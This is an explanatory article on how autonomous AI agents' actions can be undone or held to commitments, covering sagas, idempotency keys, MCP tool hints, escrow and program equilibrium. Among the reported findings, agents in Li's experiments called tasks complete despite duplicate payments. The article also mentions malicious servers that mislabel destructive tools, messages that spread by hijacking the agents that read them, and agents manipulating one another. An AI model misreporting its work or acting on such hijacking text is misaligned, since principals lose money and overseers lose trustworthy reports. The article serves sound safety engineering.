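# Undoing the actions of autonomous AI agents and binding agents to commitments

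## What it means to undo an agent's action or to bind an agent

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to outside programs, that takes a series of actions towards a goal without asking for approval of each one. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task, and deals with counterparties such as shops, airlines or other agents. Agents now buy, delete, publish and sign up by sending requests, known as tool calls, to outside programs. To protect the people affected, engineers have proposed ways to reverse an agent's action or make good the damage, and ways to hold an agent to what it, or its principal, has said it will do.

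Suppose a family gives an agent a budget of 1,500 euros to arrange a trip. The agent sends two booking requests in parallel, one for a non-refundable 900-euro flight and one for a 700-euro hotel stay that can be cancelled for a fee. Each price is below 1,500 euros, so each request passes the budget check and succeeds. The agent then emails the itinerary to the travellers. No program has malfunctioned, but the trip costs 1,600 euros, 100 more than the family allowed.

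### Taking an action back

The bookings and the email changed both the agent's own state and the world outside it. The agent's state is its memory of the task and the files in its workspace. The changes outside are called external effects: the airline has 900 euros, the hotel has a reservation and the travellers have a message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) draws a similar line, but it counts files the agent has written as part of the world and only the agent's memory as its own. An operator can always restore that memory by cutting the agent's working text back to an earlier point. Only some actions in the world can be undone. The agent can delete a file it has created, but it cannot reverse a payment that has settled.

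A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier recorded state, using a saved copy called a *snapshot*. Rolling back the trip agent to the moment before it booked leaves it with no record of the flight, but the airline still has the money. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) present *Atomix*, a system that groups an agent's tool calls so that they succeed or fail together. They give this as a reason why restoring a snapshot is not enough, because it restores the agent's memory without cancelling the booking or unsending the email. It can also make matters worse, because the restored agent may buy a second flight. Several preprints from 2026, reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), demonstrate this kind of repetition when the restoring software keeps no list of the actions that have already taken effect outside the system.

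Rollback sometimes works outside the agent's workspace, for instance on a shared file or a database. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, the principal must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The flight fails the second condition, since only the airline can cancel the charge, and the email fails the third. Even when a file meets all three, restoring the old copy also erases any edits a colleague has made since.

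If the exact earlier state can't be restored, a new action may still make up for the first one without erasing it. This is called *compensation*, and cancelling the hotel is an example. The family gets its 700 euros back minus the fee, and the hotel's books show a booking and a cancellation. Whether that counts as a remedy is a matter of judgement, and Zhai and colleagues include that judgement in their definition by requiring only that the result be acceptable under the user's revised instructions. Here the family ends up with a flight, no hotel, and 600 euros minus the fee to find another one. The cancellation request can also fail.

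An *irreversible action* is one whose effect neither rollback nor compensation can remove with the means available to the principal. The family's purchase is irreversible in this sense: the airline could refund the 900 euros out of goodwill, but the family cannot make it do so. If the same seat had been on a refundable fare, the family could have undone the purchase through compensation.

The email is harder to classify, and the literature disagrees about it. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues classify it as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least recoverable class, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The right class seems to depend on what the email said, since a correction is good enough for a wrong hotel name but does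 nothing about a leaked passport number.

The problem extends beyond email. Waghmare and Sufi drafted, with AI assistance, a register of 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for finding and calling tools. They placed 203 of the tools above the lowest class, including 115 in the least recoverable class. Sufi then rated 148 of the 536, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others were more pessimistic. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it. The figures don't measure how often agents do irreversible things in practice, but they suggest that a label such as "reversible" should come with its conditions stated.

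The remaining technique, *staging*, acts earlier, by holding back an external effect until a person or program has checked the whole task. Mohammadi and colleagues use an example very close to the family's trip, with a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a confirmation email. Their software sends the reservations at once, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and tells the agent only that the message is in a queue. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email. Database engineers call the last step, when effects become permanent, a "commit", but "making final" is clearer here because commitment means something else in this subject.

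For the family's trip, this design would need two changes. It assumes a refundable hold on the flight, so a non-refundable ticket would have to wait in the queue with the email. Staging alone would also not catch the overspending, because both bookings succeeded and the software has no failure to react to. Atomix leaves checks on meaning to a user-supplied rule that runs just before the effects become final. Here somebody would have to think of writing a rule that flight plus hotel must not exceed 1,500 euros.

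Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found them in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

### Binding an agent to what it has said

A *commitment* is a statement by or for an agent that it will or will not do something. For the trip, the agent has at least two commitments, one to the family to spend no more than 1,500 euros and one to the hotel to take the room.

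Neither statement establishes much on its own. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline whose agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. One hotel revises its offer, and the airline's agent replies with an acceptance. That message does not show which version of the offer the airline's checks covered, whether the agent had authority to spend the sum, or whether the hotel had set rooms aside. A digital signature ties the message to an account but does not show whether the account holder may bind the company.

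A *commitment device* is an arrangement that prevents someone from breaking a commitment or penalizes them for breaking it. A payment card with a limit of 1,500 euros is a simple example of the first kind, because a booking that exceeded the limit would not go through. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends the idea to conditions that a card cannot express. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent under a formal contract. Committed spending, including fees, must not exceed 2,000 euros, only the consulate may receive the passport, and every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. With each tool call, the agency's agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call meets these conditions. A separate program, the Airlock, independently determines what must be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the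 proof is correct. If the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission and has no rating, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock blocks the booking.

For the 1,500-euro trip, booking the hotel would require a proof that 900 + 700 ≤ 1,500. This check depends on whether the formal contract captures what the family meant and whether the tools' descriptions match what the tools do, not on the agent's honesty.

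Making a breach costly binds an agent less strongly but is often easier to arrange. The usual instrument is *escrow*, money or goods that a third party holds and releases only on stated conditions. The contract of Ciliberto and colleagues includes an escrow of 300 euros, which goes to the agency once it has booked three nights and the consulate has granted a visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the money returns to the family. The agency can still do the job badly and lose its fee, but the family cannot withhold the fee once the agent has proved the work complete.

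A penalty only deters someone who minds it, and it is unclear whether a language model does. The alternative is to make someone else answer for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *identity binding* for the technical part of this, in which a service verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The link need not be public. Identity binding does not directly stop an agent from doing anything, but it gives an injured counterparty someone to claim from, which matters because the law does not generally treat the agent as a person that can owe damages.

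### The proposal to build both outside the agent

Identity binding is one part of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. They contrast it with work on the agent itself, such as training it to follow instructions, and compare that work to driving lessons and infrastructure to traffic lights. Their catalogue includes rollbacks as a response to harm and commitment devices as a way to shape interactions between agents.

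Rollback here means any voiding or undoing of an agent's action, not just restoring a snapshot, and includes the interface through which somebody requests it. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. Similarly, the administrators of a messaging channel between agents could withdraw a malicious message that spreads by hijacking each agent that reads it.

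Their commitment devices include escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts. In an assurance contract, each party's pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge too, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Agents could use assurance contracts to fund something that benefits all of them, or to give up a risky activity if the others do too. For the near term, the authors favour software devices such as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money when set conditions are met. They prefer these because nobody knows how reliably language models respond to the legal threats and social norms that work on people.

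The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests, but it describes limits to both rollbacks and commitment devices. Nobody can undo a physical injury that a robot has caused. Merchants may resist rollbacks because they cannot predict demand when the rate of reversed orders varies. Somebody also has to pay for handling the requests, and easy reversal may make developers and users careless. Among commitment devices, a smart contract cannot check a building's condition without a trustworthy source of data about it. A user can get around a device built into the agent's own model by switching the agent off. A device that works may also hold people to a mistake, as when an agent misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user dislikes.

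Rollbacks and commitment devices also differ in who needs to adopt them. Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to be useful at once, even if few firms offer them, and commitment devices to become more useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements. In a later essay, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that companies have good commercial reasons to build undo functions, because customers prefer agents they can control, though a company might still hide the function for some actions. This seems right for the agent's developer, but a merchant who loses a sale when a purchase is undone is not the developer's customer and has no such reason to cooperate.

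### When one side wants a way back and the other wants finality

Being able to undo an action keeps a choice open, while a commitment closes it. The family cannot take back the 900 euros mistakenly spent on the flight, but for the airline the same payment is a commitment that held, so the seat is sold.

Economists knew about this problem long before AI agents. Kahn and Roberds (2002), in the Atlanta Federal Reserve's *Economic Review*, treat finality, the point at which a payment settles a debt for good, as something that trade between strangers depends on. Finality rules also determine who bears a loss. Choosing how final to make a payment therefore means weighing these benefits against the cost of mistaken or fraudulent transfers. Agents plausibly increase both, since they can make errors quickly and they deal with parties who know nothing about them.

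Designers of new payment systems face the same choice. Heath Tarbert, president of Circle, which issues the dollar-linked digital token USDC, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that his company was considering reversible transactions but also wanted settlement to be final. He saw an "inherent tension" between the two, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Exploring Refunds in Cases of Fraud or Disputes*. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) make a related criticism of x402, a protocol with which an agent pays for a resource and receives it in one exchange. They argue that instant, final payment suits purchases of data but is poorly suited to flights and hotel rooms, which buyers often cancel and sellers deliver later.

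They propose holding the buyer's money in escrow for a limited period, releasing it to the seller on evidence of delivery, and then allowing a refund window. These time limits have to match the hotel's. Otherwise the money may stay locked after the hotel has released the room, or the hotel may keep a room for a buyer who has already taken the money back. The authors work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and they have not yet measured it in use. *RAILS* (2026), another design for commerce between agents, instead fixes the signed obligation from the start, while settlement stays reversible for a provisional period and then becomes final.

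A window of this kind would have saved the family's trip if somebody had added the two prices together before it closed. The conflict would remain, because the seller cannot be sure of the sale while the buyer can still change their mind. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) describes a merchant in this position, with an order whose payment is still pending. If the merchant ships and the payment fails, the merchant loses the goods. If the merchant submits the charge again and the first one then settles, the customer pays twice. For a while, checking on the payment cannot help, because its outcome is not yet determined.

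Keeping proof of a commitment creates a similar difficulty. Eberhardt and Habiba store their agents' offers and acceptances as signed records on the AT Protocol, the network behind the social media service Bluesky. Other parties may keep copies, so deleting a record does not withdraw it, and a hotel that publishes its price there as evidence discloses that price permanently. The network is also not guaranteed to keep the record, so each party has to store its own proof.

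Reversal and commitment can also support each other. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules. Possible reversal is then a term of the deal, and the counterparty has taken it into account in agreeing.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

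A proof can show that no design can achieve a certain thing, but only in the simplified world the proof describes. Tests of prototypes show whether a mechanism recovers from the faults its builders chose to inject, but not how often such faults happen. Mohammadi and colleagues say they chose their fault rate for stress testing, not as an estimate of real failures.

Experiments on language-model agents test the behaviour at issue more directly, such as whether an agent stops before an irreversible step or keeps a promise that has become burdensome. Their results apply to particular models and go out of date when those models do. Some studies instead replay recordings of earlier runs. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs, so they could count how often a rule would have required a person's permission, but not determine what the agent would have done after a refusal.

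Records of deployed systems involve real money and real data, but they favor incidents that somebody noticed and published. The rules of payment systems and contract law show who bears the loss when a counterparty refuses to reverse a transaction. These rules were written mostly with people and companies in mind, so how well they fit an agent that acts between the two is partly a matter of interpretation.

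## What transaction theory says can and cannot be undone

### From all-or-nothing transactions to sagas

Most of the theory behind undoing an agent's actions comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that either all take effect or leave the data as they were. If a bank transfer fails after the debit but before the credit, the database looks up the old balance in its log and writes it back. This works because the database controls every value the transaction changed and can stop other users from reading the new values until they are final.

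Without the second condition, undoing can spread from one transaction to others. If transaction B has read a value that transaction A wrote, undoing A means undoing B too, then everything that read from B, and so on (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, 1990). Databases normally avoid these "cascading aborts" by hiding unfinished work, and they treat finished work as permanent. Hiding unfinished work makes other users wait, which is a serious problem if the task runs for hours.

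Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of shorter transactions that other users' work can run between. In the usual notation, set out in DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, the steps are T1 to Tn and each Ti has a compensating transaction Ci. Each step becomes final as soon as it finishes. If T3 fails, the system runs C2 and then C1, in reverse order because later steps often rely on earlier ones. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensations amend the partial result.

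Compensation can amend a transaction's effects without erasing them all. Korth and his co-authors give the example of a flight with 100 seats and 95 reservations. One customer books the last five seats. A second customer asks for three and is turned away. The first customer then cancels. Compensation brings the count back to 95, but the second customer still has no seats, although they would have got them if the first had never booked. Korth and his co-authors call compensation "sound" only if the result is the same as if the original transaction had never run, so this cancellation is not sound, though they find it acceptable. They prove that compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with every operation that depended on the original, meaning that their order makes no difference. Additions to and subtractions from the same total commute, but a booking that is rejected if the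 flight is full does not commute with a cancellation.

They also leave out what they call "real" actions, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile, which no later transaction can reverse. An agent's most important actions are often of this kind.

In the saga for the family's trip, T1 books the flight, T2 books the hotel and T3 sends the itinerary. Suppose a budget check after T2 finds that the total, 1,600 euros, is over budget. The system runs C2, which cancels the hotel for a fee. It then needs a C1 to undo the flight booking, but the airline offers no way to do that. The saga has followed its rules, and the family has a 900-euro flight and nowhere to stay. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses almost the same trip and calls the surviving flight "residue".

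It would help to book the hotel first. The agent could then compare the remaining 800 euros with the 900-euro fare and cancel the hotel for the fee, without ever buying the flight. This follows the advice of arc42, a reference site on software quality, not to place an irreversible step before the saga's pivot, the point after which the saga only goes forward. But reordering only works when there is just one irreversible step. If the hotel were non-refundable too, the agent could make either booking first and be left with it when the other failed.

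### When the agent cannot tell whether money moved

A saga assumes that each step clearly succeeds or fails. But if the agent sends a 700-euro payment to the hotel and the request times out, the agent can't tell from the timeout what happened. The request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through and only the reply got lost, or the request may still be in transit and take effect in a few minutes.

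If the agent repeats the payment, the family may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded and sends the itinerary, the family may arrive to find they have no room. If it asks for a refund, the hotel may pay out 700 euros it never received or, according to arc42, the original charge may go through after the refund. If it abandons the booking without asking for a refund, the family may have paid for a room they don't know they have.

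Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the hotel's list of payments and paying again only if nothing is there cannot always work. If an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when its first request is lost, it must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead slow and takes effect after an hour, the agent sees the same things for the first ten minutes, so it also sends a second request and both payments go through. More generally, if the agent finishes within time T and the list lags behind reality by λ, a first request delayed by more than T + λ produces a duplicate. The proof covers every strategy that relies only on what the agent can observe, for services that cannot recognise a repeated request.

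The proof doesn't apply if the provider guarantees a maximum processing time Δ, because the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services document such a maximum.

An *idempotency key* avoids this problem without waiting. "Idempotent" means repeating an operation has no further effect. The agent attaches a unique label to the payment request and reuses it each time it repeats the request. The service carries out at most one request per label and answers repeats with the original result, so the agent can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer. Li proves that this is enough in all the cases above, even if the network delivers one request twice. For batches of records, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

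Li then tested nine recent models on six simulated services over 25,930 runs, comparing what each agent did with a ledger of the effects that had taken place. When only the reply was lost, six frontier models told to act exactly once made duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before repeating. When the request was still in flight, the same models made duplicates in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Being able to check sometimes led to more duplicates. Agents that could immediately look up a non-repeatable action duplicated it in 28% of runs with hidden effects. When they could not look it up, they duplicated it in 13% of such runs, because they mostly asked a simulated human operator instead.

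Offering keys on every action made much more difference than better checking did. In a comparison on four models, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second. When Li tried delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. Keys that the software attached automatically gave the right result in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes. Li injected these faults deliberately, so the percentages do not show how often real payments go wrong. But agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, which suggests that an agent's own report is poor evidence.

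*RetryBench* (2026) points out that the guarantee the payment company Stripe documents for its keys depends on how long it keeps each key and on whether the repeated request has the same parameters. An agent that retries after the key has expired no longer has that guarantee. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not accept an expired key as justification for a retry.

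A status query settles whether a payment went through only if its answer is final, meaning that the service can also rule out the payment going through later. An answer of "not found" is not enough on its own, because a service can truthfully report that it has no payment on file while an earlier request is still being processed.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses what to do with the budget while a payment's outcome is unknown. In its example, a coordinator may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B pays, but A's payment times out, so the coordinator gives A's allowance to B, which spends it. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. The paper's rule is to keep the money reserved until the receiving system confirms the payment or proves that it will not happen.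 If the system does neither, the coordinator writes the allowance off. For the family, this means the agent should not spend the hotel's 700 euros elsewhere just because an hour has passed.

### Eight ways for a task to end badly

Trofimov and Novikov build a general model from cases like these. It records what happened in the world separately from the observations of the runtime, the software that runs the agent and sends its tool calls. A payment either happened or did not, but the runtime's observation of it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". The model also separates an operation, such as paying the hotel, from the attempts to carry it out, because two attempts at one payment are an error while two separate payments may be fine.

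An effect *survives* if it took place and no later action neutralised it. A run is safe if the surviving effects fit how the whole task ended, whether it was completed or abandoned. Eight anomalies in three families follow from these definitions. The last column lists what a tool would have to support for the runtime to rule out each one.

| Family | Anomaly | Example | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
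| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent repeats a timed-out payment and pays an invoice twice | Recognition of repeated attempts at one operation |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent closes an order on the assumption that a payment worked, but it did not | An authoritative outcome; where several effects are needed, a way to make them final together |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it paid | Finding out the outcome before compensating |
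| Workflow | Residue | The trip is off but the non-refundable ticket remains | Prevention of the leftover effect, or a reliable way to neutralise it |
| Workflow | Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before approval, and the approver then says no | A preview, such as a price quote, or a temporary hold |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the task reserved and later released | Tracking of which effects depend on which, and control over when they become final |
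| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file | Coordination at the shared resource |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see an effect, and when |

The uncertainty family has three members, one for each risky thing a runtime can do when an action's outcome is unknown: repeat the action, proceed as if it had worked, or compensate for it. The workflow family covers whether an effect survives, when it appears and what depends on it. The interaction family distinguishes clashes with other tasks from reactions by outsiders. Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but have not proved, that every loss of control their model can represent falls into one of these families.

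An orphaned compensation counts as an error even if the payment turns out to have gone through and the refund was needed, because the runtime issued the refund without confirming the payment. *RetryBench* likewise marks an unjustified retry as wrong even if no duplicate follows. This error is easy to avoid if the refund tool itself looks up the original payment and pays out only if it finds one. The runtime may then call the tool without first confirming the payment.

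Premature and conflicting effects are errors only under stricter guarantees. A task that can tolerate later compensation may produce effects early, and sometimes it has to. For example, an agent negotiating a price has to make an offer to learn how the seller will react.

The catalogue excludes planning errors (such as booking the wrong city), security breaches, and tools with inaccurate descriptions. If nobody adds up the two prices for the family's trip, the task completes with both bookings in place, and none of the eight patterns seems to apply. The residue appears only once something detects the overspending and cancels the trip. Price quotes would let the runtime compare 900 + 700 with the 1,500 budget before buying anything, but somebody still has to tell it to do so.

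### Four limits

A runtime that can only call tools and read their replies cannot prevent some of these anomalies, however well it is written. Trofimov and Novikov identify four such limits.

If a tool offers no way to establish the outcome of a request, no runtime can both end the task and guarantee that it avoids the following errors. Repeating the request may duplicate its effect, proceeding may leave the effect missing, compensating may refund a payment that was never made, and abandoning the task may leave partial effects in place. Waiting avoids all four errors, but the task may never end. To resolve this, the tool must provide a safe repeat that returns the original result, a status query, or a lasting acknowledgement.

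Conflicts between irreversible effects have no general repair. Suppose two agents of one company email the same customer different final prices. If the agents had changed files instead, the runtime could undo both changes and reapply them in a sensible order. It cannot unsend the emails, so it has to prevent the conflict, either through a mediator that puts the actions in order or by holding one agent's email until the other's task is settled. A person might still sort out a particular case with an apology and a discount, but that is not a general repair.

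Compensation also cannot undo what other people do in response to an action. Once a supplier has seen an order and bought materials for it, withdrawing the order does not return the materials. The supplier bought them, not the agent, so the runtime has nothing to reverse and may have no record of the purchase. It can only control who sees the order before it is final.

The last limit concerns several irreversible effects that must happen together or not at all. Suppose the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable. The runtime can hold back both purchases until every check has passed, but it must still send one before the other. If it buys the flight and then crashes, or the hotel sells its last room, the family has a flight but no hotel room. The runtime can't correctly treat the trip as complete, because a required booking is missing, or as cancelled, because the flight can't be refunded.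 Databases solve this with a two-stage protocol, in which every participant guarantees that it can complete its part before any of them makes its part final. The airline and the hotel would both have to support this protocol. Atomix has the same limit when it releases the actions it has held back.

Trofimov and Novikov argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. The limits are not equally well supported. Li's theorem proves an important part of the limit on unresolved outcomes, that checking and repeating a request cannot be safe when the request may take effect late. The limit on simultaneous effects restates a classical problem in distributed databases. The limit on outsiders' reactions follows almost directly from the meaning of compensation. The claim about conflicting effects depends most on wording, particularly on what counts as a general repair.

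All four limits restrict what anyone can guarantee. An agent that books a thousand trips may never encounter a late payment or a crash between two purchases, but neither its developer nor its principal can promise that it won't.

### What a tool's description leaves out

To stay clear of these limits, a runtime needs to know how each tool behaves. MCP lets a tool's provider attach four yes-or-no hints, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains on its blog:

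- `readOnlyHint` says that the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` says that its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it.
- `idempotentHint` says that the agent can safely call it again with the same arguments.
- `openWorldHint` says that it deals with outside parties or systems.

All four hints are optional. If a provider leaves them out, the client (the program that connects the agent to the tool) should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. A client can use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, for example before deleting files.

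None of them indicates whether anyone can undo the action. `destructiveHint` seems closest, but it only separates destroying from adding. A flight booking adds something, so on a literal reading, its provider could truthfully mark the booking tool as non-destructive even though the family can never get its money back. A tool that deletes files from a folder with full version history counts as destructive, even though the deletions are easy to reverse.

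`idempotentHint` has a narrower gap. It marks a call as safe to repeat but supplies no key for telling a retry from a second purchase. A tool that accepts a key can show this only in its list of inputs, so the runtime must check each tool separately. Trofimov and Novikov find that the hints fully cover none of their eight requirements and partly cover only the one on repeated calls. The hints don't describe status queries, refunds, temporary holds, conflicts between two actions or who can see an effect.

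In November 2025 the protocol gained an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the client a reference number for checking on a long-running request. This helps when the outcome of a request is unknown. But the reply containing the reference number can get lost, and cancelling a task only sends the tool a request to stop, without undoing what it has already done. The hints have changed little. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a guide updated in October 2026, still lists the same four.

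Adding more hints would raise the problem of trust, because a malicious server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files. When the maintainers first discussed hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it could not rely on. The maintainers responded by telling clients to distrust hints from any server they have no reason to trust. They also distinguish hints, which remain useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, whose value depends on their being true. A promise of a refund is a contract, and in their view it should not be expressed as a yes-or-no label.

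### Tools that declare their own undo

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that takes requests in plain language, proposes that services offer the undo operation themselves. For the user's own files, the command line would keep the old version of everything a command changes, so the user could undo one command much later and keep the others. This can cause a small version of the database problem. If one command installs a package and the next installs something that depends on it, undoing only the first leaves the system inconsistent.

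For outside services, the paper suggests that each operation have two *stubs*, entry points that other programs call, one to perform the action and one to undo it. The service's developer writes the undo routine and decides what undoing means. Some services might allow it only for a limited time, some might undo the action but not the payment, and some might not offer it at all.

The reply to each call would include an *undo context*, with the information needed to start the undo and any restrictions on it, such as a deadline. A service that relies on others combines their restrictions. Suppose a travel agency's tool books a hotel that allows cancellation until Friday and a car that allows it until Wednesday. The agency would return Wednesday as the deadline for the package. The proposal has no separate field for cost, though the restrictions could include a cancellation fee.

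This would have helped the family with the hotel, because the agent would have had a machine-readable deadline and cancellation routine. With the flight, the agent would have learned that the ticket was non-refundable only after buying it, because the undo context arrives with the reply. Before an irreversible action, an agent needs the same information in advance, perhaps as part of a price quote.

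The undo call can also time out, leaving the agent unsure whether it has cancelled the hotel. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each compensating step idempotent so that the system can repeat it after a failure. So the undo stub would also need a key.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues list what else a provider would have to declare. This includes how long keys remain valid, how out of date the answer to a status query may be, and whether that answer covers one attempt or only the current state. The provider should also give a deadline after which an accepted request can no longer take effect, and say whether a reply means "done" or merely "received". For refunds and cancellations, it should state which effects they reverse and what must happen first.

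It should also specify when it checks the agent's permission. If it checks only when it accepts a request, a family that withdraws permission a minute later cannot stop a payment already in progress.

A single tool cannot meet some of Trofimov and Novikov's requirements on its own. Whether two actions conflict depends on the resource they share, so whoever runs that resource must declare which actions conflict. Finalizing a flight and a hotel booking together requires the airline and the hotel chain to support the same protocol.

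The agent's developer cannot make up for missing support by keeping better records. A local log can show that the agent sent a payment request twice with the same key, but if the hotel's system ignores keys, the family still pays twice.

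## What theory says makes an agent's commitment binding

### Promises and deposits

Idempotency keys and refund tools help an agent that is trying to do what it promised, but they don't stop a counterparty from breaking its word for gain. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two travel firms have their agents exchange forecasts of hotel demand. Each agent has promised to send its firm's real forecast but could send a made-up one. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of euros, first for the firm choosing the row and then for the other firm.

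| | Other firm sends its real forecast | Other firm sends a made-up one |
|---|---|---|
| Send the real forecast | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Send a made-up forecast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating earns a firm 5 instead of 3 if the other firm is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other firm cheats. Cheating is better in both cases, so two self-interested firms both cheat and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been honest. Their promises make no difference because they don't change any payoff in the table. Each firm can work this out about the other, so neither has a reason to believe the other's promise.

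Repeated dealings can make a commitment binding, since a firm that cheats its partner may lose that partner later. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that reputation requires patient players and accurate monitoring. An agent that a family sets up for one trip has little reputation to lose. A language model might keep its promises anyway, but only experiments can show whether it does.

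A deposit changes the payoffs. Suppose each firm first hands a sum F to a third party, which keeps it with probability q if the firm cheats. Cheating now earns 5 − qF on average against an honest partner and 1 − qF against a cheating one. Honesty earns 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is better in the first if qF > 2 and in the second if qF > 1. Once qF exceeds 2, honesty is therefore the better choice whatever the other firm does.

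If enforcement is certain (q = 1), any deposit above 2,000 euros is enough. If the third party acts on only half of breaches (q = 0.5), the deposit must exceed 4,000 euros. That is more than the 3,000 euros a firm earns from an honest exchange, so some firms may lack the cash or decide the deal isn't worth the trouble.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the third party wrongly keeps an honest firm's deposit. If that chance is p, the condition becomes (q − p)F > 2. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the deposit must exceed 2,500 euros, and an honest firm loses a tenth of it on average. If the third party is as likely to punish an honest firm as a cheating one, no deposit is large enough. The firm also has to provide the money, since an agent generally has nothing of its own to forfeit.

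A player can go further and remove an option altogether. Schlegel and Sun credit the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. Suppose a hotel would accept anything above 500 euros for a room that a family values at 800. If the family's agent can pay any price, the hotel may hold out for 750. If the agent's card declines any charge above 600 and the hotel knows it, the hotel must choose between 600 euros and an empty room. The family gains from limiting what its agent can spend, but only if the hotel believes that nobody will raise the limit if it refuses 600.

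If only one firm in the forecast exchange removed its option to cheat, it would do badly, because the other could then cheat and earn 5. Each firm therefore wants to commit itself only if the other does too.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how computer programs can make such a conditional commitment. Each player submits a program that will choose a move for it, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could earn more by changing only its own program. In the usual terms, sending the real forecast is "cooperating" and sending a made-up one is "defecting".

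The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both firms submit it, both cooperate and earn 3. If one firm switches to a different program, the other firm's program defects and the switcher earns at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, even though they play only once and no court or third party is involved. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988, before it was named.

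*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) explains that this construction is fragile because both players must submit exactly the same program. If one programmer names a variable differently or adds a comment, the two programs defect against each other even though they have the same purpose.

Later versions, beginning with *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as the logic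 it uses proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other program will too.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If there is a short enough proof of the statement "both copies cooperate", each copy finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The logical system can prove this from the copies' code. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

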